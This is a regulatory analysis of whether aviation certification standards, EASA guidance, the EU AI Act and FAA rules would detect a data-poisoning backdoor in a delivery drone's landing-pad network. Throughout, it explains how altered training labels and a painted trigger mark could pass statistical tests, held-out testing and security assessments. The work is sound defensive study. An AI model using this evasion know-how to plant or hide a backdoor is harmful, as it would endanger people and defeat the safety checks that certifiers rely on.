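A separate aviation standard, DO-200B, covers the processing of aeronautical data, such as the runway positions in navigation databases. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests in passing that it could be extended to machine-learning data. The idea has some appeal because an extended standard could require every organisation that handled an image to record where it came from and to show that it had passed the image on unchanged.

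Such a record would protect the images in transit and in storage. It would not help much against a dishonest supplier at the start of the chain, who could alter an image, record it as an original and deliver it with paperwork that showed no tampering.

Checking the content is also harder for images than for navigation data. A surveyor can remeasure the position of a runway threshold and compare it with the database, but a training image has no single correct value to check against. Someone can mark the centre of the pad again and compare it with the label, though this would find nothing if the attacker used a method that leaves every label correct. To help here, DO-200B would need new rules about what makes an image acceptable, as well as a wider scope.

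### The case for the existing process

Supporters of DO-178C could fairly reply that a backdoor needs an attacker with access, and that a disciplined process gives fewer people access. Configuration control makes it risky for insiders to swap files. Quality assurance must show that the work followed the approved plans, so if those plans specify which suppliers the company may use and how it audits them, someone must confirm that the audits took place. Independence means that the person who verifies a piece of work did not produce it, so a single dishonest employee would find it harder to both add altered images and approve them.

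The record of the DO-178 standards also deserves some weight. In 2012, after about two decades of the previous edition, Holloway noted that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. (This was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software acted on false sensor readings much as its designers had specified.) The record mostly concerns honest mistakes in conventional code, but it suggests that companies that follow the process control their work closely.

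Independent checking could even expose a crude version of the attack in the reference case. If 1 per cent of the images carry shifted labels, a second team that relabelled a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The team would then have to recognise that this was more than a clerical slip, perhaps by noticing that the bad labels all belonged to pads with the same mark. The check would take a few hours, probably less work than any other useful step the company could take.

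DO-178C adds its independence requirements for verification at level B, and EASA currently keeps learned components below that level, so the standard doesn't require independent verification for them. The process also works best against an intruder or a lone employee. In the reference case, the attacker is a supplier that the company has decided to trust, and the supplier could pass an audit of its procedures even if one person there had altered a few hundred images. These controls are worth having because they make an attack harder and leave a record for investigators, but they don't test the images or the network for a backdoor.

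### The industry's own finding

In 2021, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE compared existing aviation standards with the usual way of developing machine learning and issued a statement of concerns (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). The scope note in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) covers software, hardware and system development standards for both aircraft and ground systems. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) describes the document as an analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, in *Aviation Week*, reported the committee's conclusion that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would have to develop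 new means of compliance.

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the committee's concerns and list ARP4754B and DO-178C among the standards that do not suit systems specified by data. Two of the concerns come close to the reference case: gaps in training data can lead to unintended behaviour, and such behaviour is hard to predict and detect with conventional methods. The committee's finding supports the view that DO-178C leaves the training data largely unexamined, but it is about errors, and none of the concerns in the summary involves an attacker.

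Dmitriev and colleagues found that a machine-learning system at level D can meet all the applicable objectives of DO-178C and ARP4754A with standard methods, provided that the company uses their workflow. Their finding and the committee's conclusion can both be right, because meeting every objective at level D may still give too little confidence in a learned component. For the delivery drone, the company could comply in full without anyone asking where the images came from.

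None of the objectives that Holloway and Graydon set out requires an applicant to look for tampering in training data, but the standard's text can't show what happens in a particular project. Holloway and Graydon argue that whether the evidence is adequate depends on the details of each project, and suggest that assessors may differ in how much proof they demand that the underlying data is sound. The FAA circular tells applicants to provide, on request, any data needed to show that they have met the objectives. An assessor who knew about backdoors could ask the drone company about its image supplier, and a careful company might have investigated the supplier already. Another company could meet the same objectives with much less thought. Telling the two companies apart would require their plans, review records and correspondence with the authority, which companies seldom publish.

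## What EASA's machine-learning guidance and the draft industry standard ask for

A company can satisfy DO-178C without looking closely at its training images. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA tries to close that gap by shifting the focus from code to data and training. The agency calls this learning assurance, which it defines as planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process.

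That definition covers only "errors". EASA deals with attackers separately, in the parts of the document on information security and on the applicant's organisation, and it asks for poisoned data to be considered only in those parts.

Issue 02, from March 2024, isn't binding, but EASA may apply it to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records how the agency and an applicant will handle an unusual feature of a design.

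Issue 02 may not cover the delivery drone. EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority the machine has. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, it can act by itself, but a person oversees it fully and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or plays no part. Issue 02 covers only the first two levels. The drone in the reference case steers by the network's output while nobody can intervene, so it looks like Level 3. If a remote pilot watched each landing and could take over, it might count as Level 2. EASA has considered delivery pads, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting obstacles on them among the uses of computer vision in drones.

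### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down one side from the system's requirements to the code, then up the other side, checking each level against its requirements. EASA adds a V for learning, making the drawing a W. In the first V, the applicant writes requirements for the machine-learning constituent and its data, collects and prepares the images, trains the network and tests it. In the second, engineers convert the trained network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer and test it again. EASA expects the older standard, DO-178C, to cover turning the network into software in this second V.

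A backdoor would pass through the second V intact. Engineers run the onboard version on the same test images as the trained one and explain any difference in performance. If the conversion accidentally removed the backdoor and someone noticed, the removal would count as an unwanted change in behaviour. The company therefore has to catch the supplier's images in the first V or through its security work.

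### Requirements for the images

The applicant first writes data quality requirements under EASA's objective DA-04. These cover the accuracy of the data, the quality of the labels, where the data came from, protection against corruption in storage and transmission, and how independent the training and test images are of each other. EASA's starting point for these requirements is ED-76A, the European equivalent of DO-200B. EASA has therefore already considered extending the rules for navigation data to training data.

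Two notes to DA-04 matter a great deal for the reference case. One concerns data from outside the company. EASA would let the applicant treat a later stage in the pipeline as the data's origin, provided the applicant explains how the source managed the data before that point. The drone company could therefore declare that its images originate on the day the supplier delivers them. Its own records would then be complete from that day on, but it would rely on the supplier's account of what happened earlier.

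The second note covers deliberate corruption, and for "data set poisoning" EASA refers the applicant to the part of the document on organisations. An engineer who checks images under the data management objectives therefore has a list of accidental problems to look for, while someone else, possibly in another department, has the list of possible attacks.

The data management objectives cover how the applicant collects, labels and verifies images. Under DM-01, the applicant should identify its sources and collect data that fits the ODD and the quality requirements. Under DM-02, it should make sure that the labels meet those requirements too, and if an outside firm does the labelling, the applicant sets the quality the firm must achieve. Under DM-07, it should verify the data throughout, and EASA suggests several ways to do this.

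One suggested way to check completeness is to divide the ODD into cells and count the images in each. Suppose the company has 20,000 images and splits height into ten bands, time of day into four, weather into three and brightness into five. That gives 600 cells with about 33 images each. If 200 images are altered, they add one image to every third cell on average. They count as ordinary pad images, so they make the collection look very slightly more complete.

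Representativeness means that the images follow the distribution expected in service. For simple features such as brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. With 20,000 images and the usual 5 per cent significance level, the test detects gaps above about 0.0096. If 1 per cent of the images are altered, they can shift the curve by at most 0.01, and only if their brightness doesn't overlap with that of the rest. If they are about as bright as the other pad images, the shift is close to zero.

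EASA accepts that simple features may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. It describes a more general tool, developed with Daedalean, that estimates the probability that a set of data belongs to the expected distribution. Such a tool could pick out pads with an odd mark if engineers built it from images they already trusted, but it would be much less useful if they built it from the supplier's batch.

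The check on accuracy is more promising. EASA lists errors the applicant should look for, including labelling mistakes and errors from relying on a single source, and asks for special attention to the labels. An applicant that took this seriously would probably have a second team relabel a sample, an inexpensive check that could expose shifted labels.

Another useful instruction from EASA is to pay particular attention to detecting and managing novelties while refining the ODD. A pad with an unfamiliar mark fits this category best. Someone who checked the images for features with no matching parameter might well question an unexplained mark on 200 pads, though whether anyone looks that closely would depend on the company.

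### Training and testing the network

At the planning stage of learning management, objective LM-02 requires the applicant to record its choice of model, algorithm and training environment, and to confirm that the system can't learn in service. EASA doesn't yet accept systems that do. That restriction rules out one kind of poisoning, in which an attacker feeds misleading scenes to a drone that keeps learning as it flies.

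Under LM-03, the applicant should document what credit it seeks from the training environment (the hardware and software used for training) and qualify the environment accordingly. Like tool qualification under DO-330, this wouldn't reveal altered images.

Most of the remaining objectives deal with testing. EASA asks for separate training, validation and test sets. Engineers use the validation set to compare candidate networks during development and keep the test set for the end. For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the other two, although EASA says it could relax this for less critical applications. The rule only concerns shared images, so a company that split one supplier's collection at random would satisfy it.

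Suppose the company keeps back 4,000 of its 20,000 images for testing, and 40 of the 200 altered ones end up among them with their shifted labels. A network that locates every pad correctly will be marked wrong on those 40, an error rate of 1 per cent, while a network with the backdoor can match all 4,000 labels. EASA notes that developers usually choose the model with the lowest error on the validation set. If that set also contains altered images, this practice will favour the network with the backdoor.

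LM-04 asks for something that DO-178C has no equivalent of, a quantified limit on how much worse the network might perform in service than it did in development. For a measure of a model family's complexity *d* (the VC dimension), *N* training images and a tolerated chance *δ* that the limit fails, EASA gives the bound

gap < √[(*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

With *d* = 1,000, which is very small for an image network, *N* = 20,000 and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is 0.43. A network with a 1 per cent error rate in development could still have a 44 per cent error rate in the air. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 125 million images. EASA says that such bounds are often too loose for large models and suggests using a big test set instead. By a standard inequality, 10,000 test images are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

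That is a respectable result for ordinary flying, but it doesn't help with the supplier's images. Both methods limit the average error over images drawn in the same way as the development data, whereas an attacker who paints a mark on a pad chooses the image. The network could be wrong about every marked pad without breaking either limit, as long as marked pads almost never occur in the test data.

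LM-11 comes closer to a useful search, though apparently by accident. It calls for an analysis of how stable the training is, and EASA's examples of disturbances include replaced data points and labelling errors. If the company trained a second network without the supplier's batch and then ran it on that batch, the network would locate the marked pads correctly, and its answers would differ from their labels by 100 pixels each time. Somebody would then have to explain why all the discrepancies involved the same mark.

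EASA doesn't propose this, but it does propose k-fold sampling for a different objective. In k-fold sampling, engineers repeatedly train on most of the data and test on the rest. If they divide the data at random into five parts, each training run still includes about 160 of the 200 altered images, so every network learns the backdoor. They would have to divide the data by supplier instead. Even then, a poisoning method that leaves the labels correct would produce no disagreement.

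Under LM-13, the applicant tests the trained network in adverse conditions. The test cases should include out-of-distribution inputs, which differ statistically from the data used to develop the network, and "adversarial" inputs, which EASA describes as cases that don't come from the requirements but may affect the constituent's behaviour. A landing pad with an unfamiliar mark would be a good adversarial case, but the testers would have to think of the mark that triggers the backdoor.

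EASA also hopes that mathematical proof will help here, but notes that such methods seem limited to local evaluations for now. A local proof typically shows that the network's answer barely changes when every pixel of a given image changes slightly. A painted mark changes a few pixels by a lot, so the proof does not cover it.

### Poisoning as a security risk

Three security objectives, IS-01 to IS-03, are closer to the reference case than anything in learning assurance. EASA wants the part of the assessment that contains them done for every application, although it also allows the security objectives to be scaled with risk.

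Under IS-01, the applicant should identify the security risks that could affect safety for each AI-based system "and its data sets", including AI-specific threats. In its suggested means of compliance, EASA names three kinds of attack. Evasion uses adversarial examples. An "oracle" attack probes a model with chosen inputs to learn how it works, often to prepare for a more harmful attack. Poisoning alters data to change the algorithm's behaviour "in a chosen direction", which fairly describes what happened at the drone company's supplier.

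The concept paper therefore passes the first test of coverage, since it names the threat. Its wording on the second test is softer. The objective says the applicant *should* identify AI-specific threats, and the suggested means lists poisoning among the aspects the applicant *could* address. A company could still argue for leaving poisoning out, but it would need a good case because the objective itself mentions data sets.

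Under IS-02, the applicant should document its approach to mitigating the risks. EASA refers applicants to a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for a list of controls specific to machine learning, and notes that some appear consistent with its learning assurance objectives. To address the risk of altered images, the company might audit the supplier, relabel a sample and buy from more than one source.

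Under IS-03, the applicant should then verify that the controls are effective, which is more than most rules that apply to drones require. EASA's example for poisoning is STRIP, a technique that blends an input with other images and flags it as suspicious if the model's answer stays unusually constant. EASA says applicants could use STRIP before the model enters service, but it doesn't require the technique or set a pass mark.

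A company could apply IS-03 strictly by planting known alterations in copies of its data and checking whether its controls found them. If it planted 59 alterations and the controls caught them all, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 95 per cent of alterations of that kind. It couldn't say the same of other kinds, which an attacker could use. Another company could submit a supplier audit and a review meeting as its evidence, and it would be unclear from the text of IS-03 alone whether that was enough.

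EASA says that the security of machine learning is still under study and that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. It also warns that a machine-learning application's initial protection may degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems designed to fail "safely and securely" under an unforeseen attack.

This makes it hard to say that the concept paper passes the third test, whether the required work is effective. EASA asks for proof that the controls work, but it believes that no control in this field always works. These positions are compatible because an applicant only has to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. A drone that climbs away from a doubtful landing pad might be acceptable even with a backdoor in its network, but the concept paper can't guarantee that outcome.

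In its concept paper, EASA lets applicants add a monitor or a traditional backup system when they can't fully meet the learning assurance objectives, but it says this option isn't meant to make up for gaps in the information security objectives. So the drone company couldn't use a second system that also locates the pad as a reason to skip its poisoning assessment. It could presumably still list that system as a mitigation under IS-02.

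EASA wants applicants to record data in service after approval and set thresholds that would reveal a loss of safety margin. A backdoor's effect could stay below such thresholds for a long time. If three of a fleet's 10,000 monthly landings are at marked pads and each of those landings is a metre off, the average landing error rises by 0.3 millimetres. A near-miss report, which EASA also wants applicants to collect, would be a better clue than the average.

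The last relevant provision, ORG-02, applies to the company as a whole. It asks organisations to assess security risks continuously during design, production and operation. EASA's suggested scenarios include unauthorised changes to the training, validation and test data, which covers the case where altered labels corrupt the test as well as the training. EASA wrote ORG-02 to prepare companies for Part-IS, the new EU rules on information security, which it dates to October 2025 and February 2026.

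### From the AI Act to aviation rules

A drone maker has a legal duty concerning poisoned data only if aviation law imposes one. The EU has started to introduce such a duty through its AI Act. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) describes the Act as a general, risk-based framework that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and whose obligations apply in phases.

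Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. In that section, Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, which is an attack on the training data, and model poisoning, which is tampering with a pre-trained component that a developer builds on.

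Article 15 easily passes the first two tests. It clearly covers altered training images, whereas the American Part 108 proposal may not. It sets a goal for effectiveness but does not specify how to meet it.

However, Article 15 doesn't apply to aircraft directly. The Act leaves aviation largely to its own legislation, and Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Under that amendment, when the European Commission adopts rules on airworthiness or unmanned aircraft that concern AI systems used as safety components, it must take the requirements of Section 2 into account. "Taking into account" leaves room to adapt the requirements. The drone company has no obligations under Article 15 until an aviation rule imposes them, so it needs to watch the dates of EASA's rulemaking.

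EASA's terms of reference divide that rulemaking into four parts. The agency first proposes a general framework in response to Section 2 of the Act, then generic means of compliance and guidance. It then adapts the rules for the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies, and finally the rules for other domains, such as aerodromes. The work builds on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so IS-01 to IS-03 are the natural starting point for anything on poisoning.

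The first public result was Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as a response to the same section of the Act, so a complete version must address data poisoning in some form. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent. Such rules can name a threat and require applicants to act on it, but they usually leave the question of which methods work to the supporting guidance.

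Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal would help the industry prepare for requirements on Level 1 and Level 2 systems. A drone that lands with nobody able to override it would again fit those levels poorly. The article also said that a second proposal, due in 2026, would carry the general framework into the rules of each aviation domain, the step that would matter for drones. EASA's list of its recent work for the September conference included the first proposal but not the second.

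On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and covers Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent during the operation. That would bring the reference drone within the guidance for the first time. The changes EASA announced don't include data poisoning.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that the guidance remains non-binding and that applicants would still have to carry out the full security assessment. Two of the changes it describes could affect the drone company. The first is that off-the-shelf models would be cautiously allowed, under strict limits on criticality. A company that built its landing network on a ready-made model would inherit any backdoor already in it, and even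 a perfect record of the company's own images would not reveal that backdoor.

The second is a "net safety benefit". If an applicant can show that an AI system makes operations safer overall, the system's assurance level could be lowered by one, within limits and subject to an EASA board. Issue 02 does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning constituent. For a landing network, dropping from level C to level D would remove some of the checks on its software. The evidence for the benefit would also come mostly from ordinary landings, which a backdoor does not affect.

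The most detailed text on poisoning comes from outside aviation. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5). The table of contents in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and the same headings for model poisoning. The draft has a clause on testing resistance to poisoning and another on acceptance criteria. It also aims to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, which IS-03 lacks.

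On paper, this draft is the best candidate for passing the third test, but it states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that it doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. For a landing network, much would depend on how strong that justification had to be.

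National standards bodies have had the draft for formal comment since May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC forecast publication on 12 January 2027. Companies normally follow such standards because, once the EU has officially cited one, a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the law. But that law affects aviation, and therefore the drone company, only through Article 108. EASA could still borrow from the standard, and it said in Issue 02 that it was following the committee's work.

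### The industry standard

The aviation industry has been drafting its own standard since the SAE and EUROCAE committee concluded in 2021 that the existing ones weren't adequate. SAE calls the new standard ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. According to its title, it covers development and assurance considerations for aeronautical systems implemented with machine learning. EASA expects to use this work to complete part of its own suggested means of compliance, and says that the parameters of an ODD should come from industry standards. If regulators recognise the finished document, it will likely play roughly the same role for learned components as DO-178C does for ordinary software.

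Draft 7 of the standard covers models that developers train offline by supervised learning, up to DAL C. The reference case fits within those limits, since the company trains its network on labelled images before the drone flies and EASA wouldn't currently accept a higher level. However, Draft 7 excludes information security. It would give an applicant a structured process for managing data and training, but wouldn't require them to consider whether somebody had altered the images on purpose.

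There is a reasonable case for leaving security out. Aviation already handles security in separate standards with their own specialists, and a document covering both subjects might take even longer to agree on. Many of the controls would also overlap, because good records and careful label checks help against both mistakes and attacks.

Searching for labelling mistakes and searching for an attack require different samples. A reviewer who expects random errors can satisfy Draft 7 by checking a few hundred images and accepting a small error rate. In a collection of 20,000 images, an error rate of 1 per cent might look tolerable, but those 200 bad labels could be the whole attack. A reviewer who suspected poisoning would ask what the bad labels had in common, even if there were very few.

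Draft 7 therefore fails the second test, and the third doesn't apply because the draft requires no work against poisoning that could be judged. Its data management could still reveal a crude alteration by chance, much as EASA's DM objectives could.

The same committee plans to deal with security in a separate report. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page on *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, listed ED-324 and an "Assessment of Information Security concerns" for AI-based systems as drafts, both with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information for the standard and a report on use cases were due six months later.

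Judging by its title, the security report seems to be an analysis of problems, like the committee's 2021 statement of concerns, and EUROCAE lists it as a report, not a standard. The drone company could learn a good deal about poisoned images from it, but an authority would have to add its own requirement to make the company look for them. In Europe, the obvious model for that requirement is EASA's IS-01 to IS-03.

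## Whether aviation security rules reach the training data

EASA's concept paper and the draft industry standard both distinguish attacks from errors, and aviation has a family of standards that deals only with attacks. Unlike DO-178C, these standards require a company to consider who might want to harm its aircraft and how. But they mostly concern intruders who break into an aircraft's computers, and the supplier in the reference case altered its images before the aircraft existed.

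### The standards and their central term

RTCA and EUROCAE jointly publish the security standards, as they do DO-178C. DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) sets out a process for finding and reducing security risks. DO-356A (ED-203A) gives methods for carrying out that process, and DO-355 (ED-204) covers the security of aircraft in service. These standards form a separate family because, according to the scope statement of DO-356A, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption".

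The security standards require people to look for an attack only if it is an "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", or IUEI. RTCA defines this as a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft because of human action. The action has to involve unauthorised access to information or to aircraft system interfaces, or their unauthorised use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction. The definition includes the consequences of malware and "forged data" but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance.

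In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) recognises these documents as an acceptable means of compliance, though an applicant may propose another. It applies to companies seeking a type certificate for a new aircraft, among others, so it could reach a delivery drone at SAIL V or VI. A company that declares compliance at SAIL III does not apply for a type certificate. The decision that introduced AMC 20-42 also added cybersecurity provisions to EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, but it amended no specifications written for drones.

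### The risk assessment

AMC 20-42 calls for a "product information security risk assessment". The applicant first describes the security environment, including assumptions about outside organisations and their processes. In the reference case, a company could assume that its image supplier is trustworthy. An assessor might challenge that assumption, but if nobody did, the assessment would exclude the altered images at the first step.

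If the company makes no such assumption, it next identifies its assets, the things an attacker might target or use. These should include the network's weights. The company then traces the paths by which an attacker could reach each asset. Paths to the weights include the drone's software updates, the company's own servers, and the supplier's images.

The company then works out how a successful attack would affect safety. It can use the safety assessment, which should already give a severity for "wrong pad position with no warning". It also judges how difficult the attack would be, given the protections in place. The attack would be fairly easy for the supplier's employee, whose job includes editing pad images.

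EASA assesses risk by combining the severity of a threat's effect with the difficulty of the attack. If the risk is unacceptable, the applicant adds protections, checks that they work and repeats the assessment until the remaining risk is acceptable. EASA sets no fixed threshold for acceptable risk. It notes that a threat with a major safety effect may be unacceptable for a large aeroplane but acceptable for a large helicopter. A drone company could therefore argue for even more tolerance, at least where its drones fly over few people.

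Under AMC 20-42, applicants check their protections through analysis, inspections, reviews and robustness tests. When necessary, they must also test them as a potential adversary would. For a landing network, that could mean hiring a team to try to slip altered images past the company's controls. DO-178C has no comparable requirement. However, AMC 20-42 doesn't specify when such testing is necessary, and a company with a supplier audit might argue that the testing was unnecessary.

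The assessment should conclude either that the system has "no identifiable vulnerabilities" or that nobody can exploit its vulnerabilities to cause an unacceptable hazard. The word "identifiable" leaves a gap for backdoors, because a company could search honestly, find nothing and meet the first condition with a backdoor still in the network. The word is reasonable for ordinary software, where engineers can search for known kinds of flaw.

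AMC 20-42 is more useful after approval. When someone reports an occurrence in service, the applicant should consider whether an attack caused it. The applicant should also assess new threats that earlier assessments didn't foresee, which could include a newly published poisoning method. If the drone missed a marked pad, the applicant would have to consider sabotage as well as a gust of wind or a dirty lens. That should shorten the search for the cause, but the search would begin only after at least one bad landing.

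The standards body ASTM has a simpler standard for small aeroplanes, F3532. Its 2023 edition, *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*, requires applicants to address threats that could cause hazardous or catastrophic failures. Level C usually means that a software failure would be major, one grade below hazardous. A drone company that applied F3532 could therefore leave a level C landing network out of the required work. Applicants must also justify using the practice for anything other than the aeroplanes it was written for.

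### Altered images as an "electronic interaction"

Whether the supplier's act counts as an IUEI is open to argument, and the texts support both answers.

The wording of the definition supports including tampering with training data. The supplier's employee modified information without permission, and the result could affect an aircraft. The definition refers to information "and/or" aircraft system interfaces, so the information doesn't have to be on the aircraft. It also sets no time limit between the act and its effect. An image whose label puts the pad in the wrong place could reasonably be called "forged data".

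The case for excluding training data relies more on the surrounding text. RTCA describes airworthiness security as protecting an aircraft's airworthiness from these interactions, and when the employee edited the images there was no aircraft to interact with. EASA asks applicants to assess the information systems of "products, parts or equipment", and a supplier's image collection is none of these. ASTM (2023) defines assets as resources of "the aircraft and systems". FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed rule for large aeroplanes, lists possible sources of vulnerabilities, such as maintenance laptops, USB devices, wireless sensors and the internet. Training data isn't on the list, although the FAA gives the items only as examples.

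The word "unauthorized" is also hard to apply here, because the employee had permission to edit the images, and the drone company chose to train on them and load the resulting model. As a matter of common sense, permission to label images surely doesn't extend to labelling them falsely. But security controls usually enforce permissions to open and change files, and they can't detect whether a label is false.

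The wording of the definition favours including the altered images, but the work that the standards base on it mostly concerns the finished aircraft. A company could reasonably cover the images by listing the weights as the asset and the supplier's images as a path to them, but it could also use the same documents to defend leaving them out. EASA's concept paper avoids this ambiguity by explicitly mentioning data sets in objective IS-01.

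### The mark on the pad

A printed mark is harder to fit under the definition because it is a physical object and the definition excludes physical attacks. The older standard ED-202, whose scope text GlobalSpec reproduces, is narrower and refers to "electronic information or electronic aircraft system interfaces"; a painted mark is neither. A customer also needs no authorisation to paint a mark on a driveway.

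The FAA's exclusions arguably don't cover a mark painted on a landing pad. Its examples of what it means to exclude are bad maintenance, contaminated fuel and cut wires, which all involve physical access to the aircraft, and whoever paints the mark never touches the drone. The mark sends misleading information through a sensor, and the FAA lists digital data from GPS among the possible sources of vulnerabilities, so a camera could be treated as an interface like any other. But a GPS receiver takes in a coded signal that an attacker has to forge, whereas the camera in the reference case accurately records a pad with a mark on it.

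The exclusion therefore probably covers the mark taken alone. But the backdoor requires two acts, altering the training images and placing the mark, and only one of them has to meet the definition of an IUEI. If altering the images counts, the company can treat the mark as the condition under which the damage appears. If neither act counts, the security standards don't apply to the reference case.

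### American rules for large aeroplanes and one delivery drone

Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has dealt with electronic attacks on airliners by writing special conditions for individual designs. Its August 2024 proposal would turn these into general rules for transport-category airplanes, engines and propellers, including a requirement to provide instructions for maintaining the protections. The FAA says this would largely continue its current practice.

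The rule has been slow to arrive. In December 2025, the Aerospace Industries Association said in its *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) that it expected the rule in the second half of 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), the FAA had not sent a final version for White House review by 1 June 2026, and that day it published another special condition, for a modified Boeing 757. The rule was still a proposal in July, when the US Government Accountability Office published *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026).

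GAO found that the FAA's special conditions and proposed rule together match all the key practices it had identified for reducing cyber risk to aircraft electronics. These practices are general, such as choosing security measures, assessing whether they work and monitoring them. None concerns training data, so the finding is weak evidence that the rules address poisoning. GAO also describes a 2024 law that tells the FAA to set up regular screening of software-based systems for signs of compromise. Screening could detect weights on a drone that differ from the approved ones, but in the reference case they would match, because the company approved the version with the backdoor.

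The final rule wouldn't apply to drones, but the FAA's criteria for Wing's Hummingbird delivery drone also use the term IUEI. The Hummingbird weighs about 15 pounds, and one pilot may supervise up to 20. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) requires Wing to protect the drone's equipment, systems and networks from IUEI by showing that it has identified, assessed and mitigated the risks "as necessary". A separate section requires Wing to test all software that could affect safety, use configuration management and have a system for reporting problems. A backdoor could pass all three requirements for the same reasons it could pass DO-178C.

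An airline pilots' union asked the FAA to go further and require proof that nobody could hack the drone's radio link. The FAA replied that this was too specific for general criteria and that the means of compliance would set the level of detail. It would presumably give the same answer about training images. The published criteria neither require nor rule out investigating an image supplier, so whether that happens depends on what the company and the FAA agree on.

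The criteria are stricter about landing. During durability and reliability tests, the FAA counts any landing outside the sites in the approved test plan as a failure and may reset the accumulated flight hours to zero. A drone with the backdoor from the reference case could fail this test if somebody put the mark that triggers the backdoor on a test pad, but nobody would have a reason to do so.

### Part-IS and the companies outside it

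The EU's Part-IS rules apply to organisations, so a duty to check suppliers fits more naturally in them than in product rules, which apply to the aircraft. Part-IS requires an information security management system, a standing process for finding and treating risks that could affect aviation safety.

Part-IS consists of two regulations. Regulation 2022/1645 has applied since 16 October 2025 to approved design and production organisations and to aerodromes. Regulation 2023/203 has applied since 22 February 2026 to airlines, maintenance companies, training organisations and others. EASA explains in *To which organisations does Part-IS apply?* that it chose "information security" over "cybersecurity" to include threats outside the digital world. Part-IS therefore covers threats such as a dishonest employee at a supplier, even if the aircraft doesn't exist yet.

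An organisation under Part-IS has to identify the data, systems and services it relies on, and the links with other organisations that could expose it to risk. An image supplier fits that description. The contracting rules require the organisation to oversee only contractors that carry out its information security work, such as a firm that monitors its network. A company that sells images of landing pads does no such work, so the duty to address the risk from that company comes from the general risk assessment. *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, a legal summary on Mondaq, advises companies to review their contracts with critical suppliers, and a drone company could use that review to demand audits or records of who labelled each image.

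Part-IS is written in general terms. An appendix to the guidance in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Information Security* (2024) matches Part-IS tasks to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001, which cover information security in any industry. EASA's answers about who must comply don't mention AI or training data. The agency links Part-IS to them in objective ORG-02 of its machine-learning concept paper, so a company that read only the Part-IS material would have to make the link itself.

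Many drone makers are outside these rules. On the design and production side, Part-IS covers organisations approved under Part 21, the EU's rules for certifying aircraft and their makers. EASA states that declared design organisations are out of scope. A company doesn't need a Part 21 approval to sell drones for open-category flights, declare compliance at SAIL III, or get a design verification report at SAIL IV. The drone makers that Part-IS covers are mainly those seeking a type certificate, which already face the closest scrutiny. Part-IS also covers providers of U-space, the digital traffic services for drones, so the service that clears a delivery flight may have to manage its information security even when the drone's designer doesn't.

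The image supplier isn't covered either, unless it holds its own aviation approval. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, a UK bill introduced in November 2025 would let the Civil Aviation Authority designate critical suppliers and regulate them directly. These could include a seller of landing-pad images, though that would be an unusual choice.

### What manufacturers asked for

The manufacturers' own security specialists think the existing standards fall short. In February 2024, a committee with members from GE Aerospace, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman published the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation*, which states that current guidance "does not provide any protection against data poisoning". The committee thinks DO-178C, DO-326A and DO-356A may help secure machine-learning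 software on the aircraft but can't protect the aircraft completely, because someone can also tamper with the data or the training environment.

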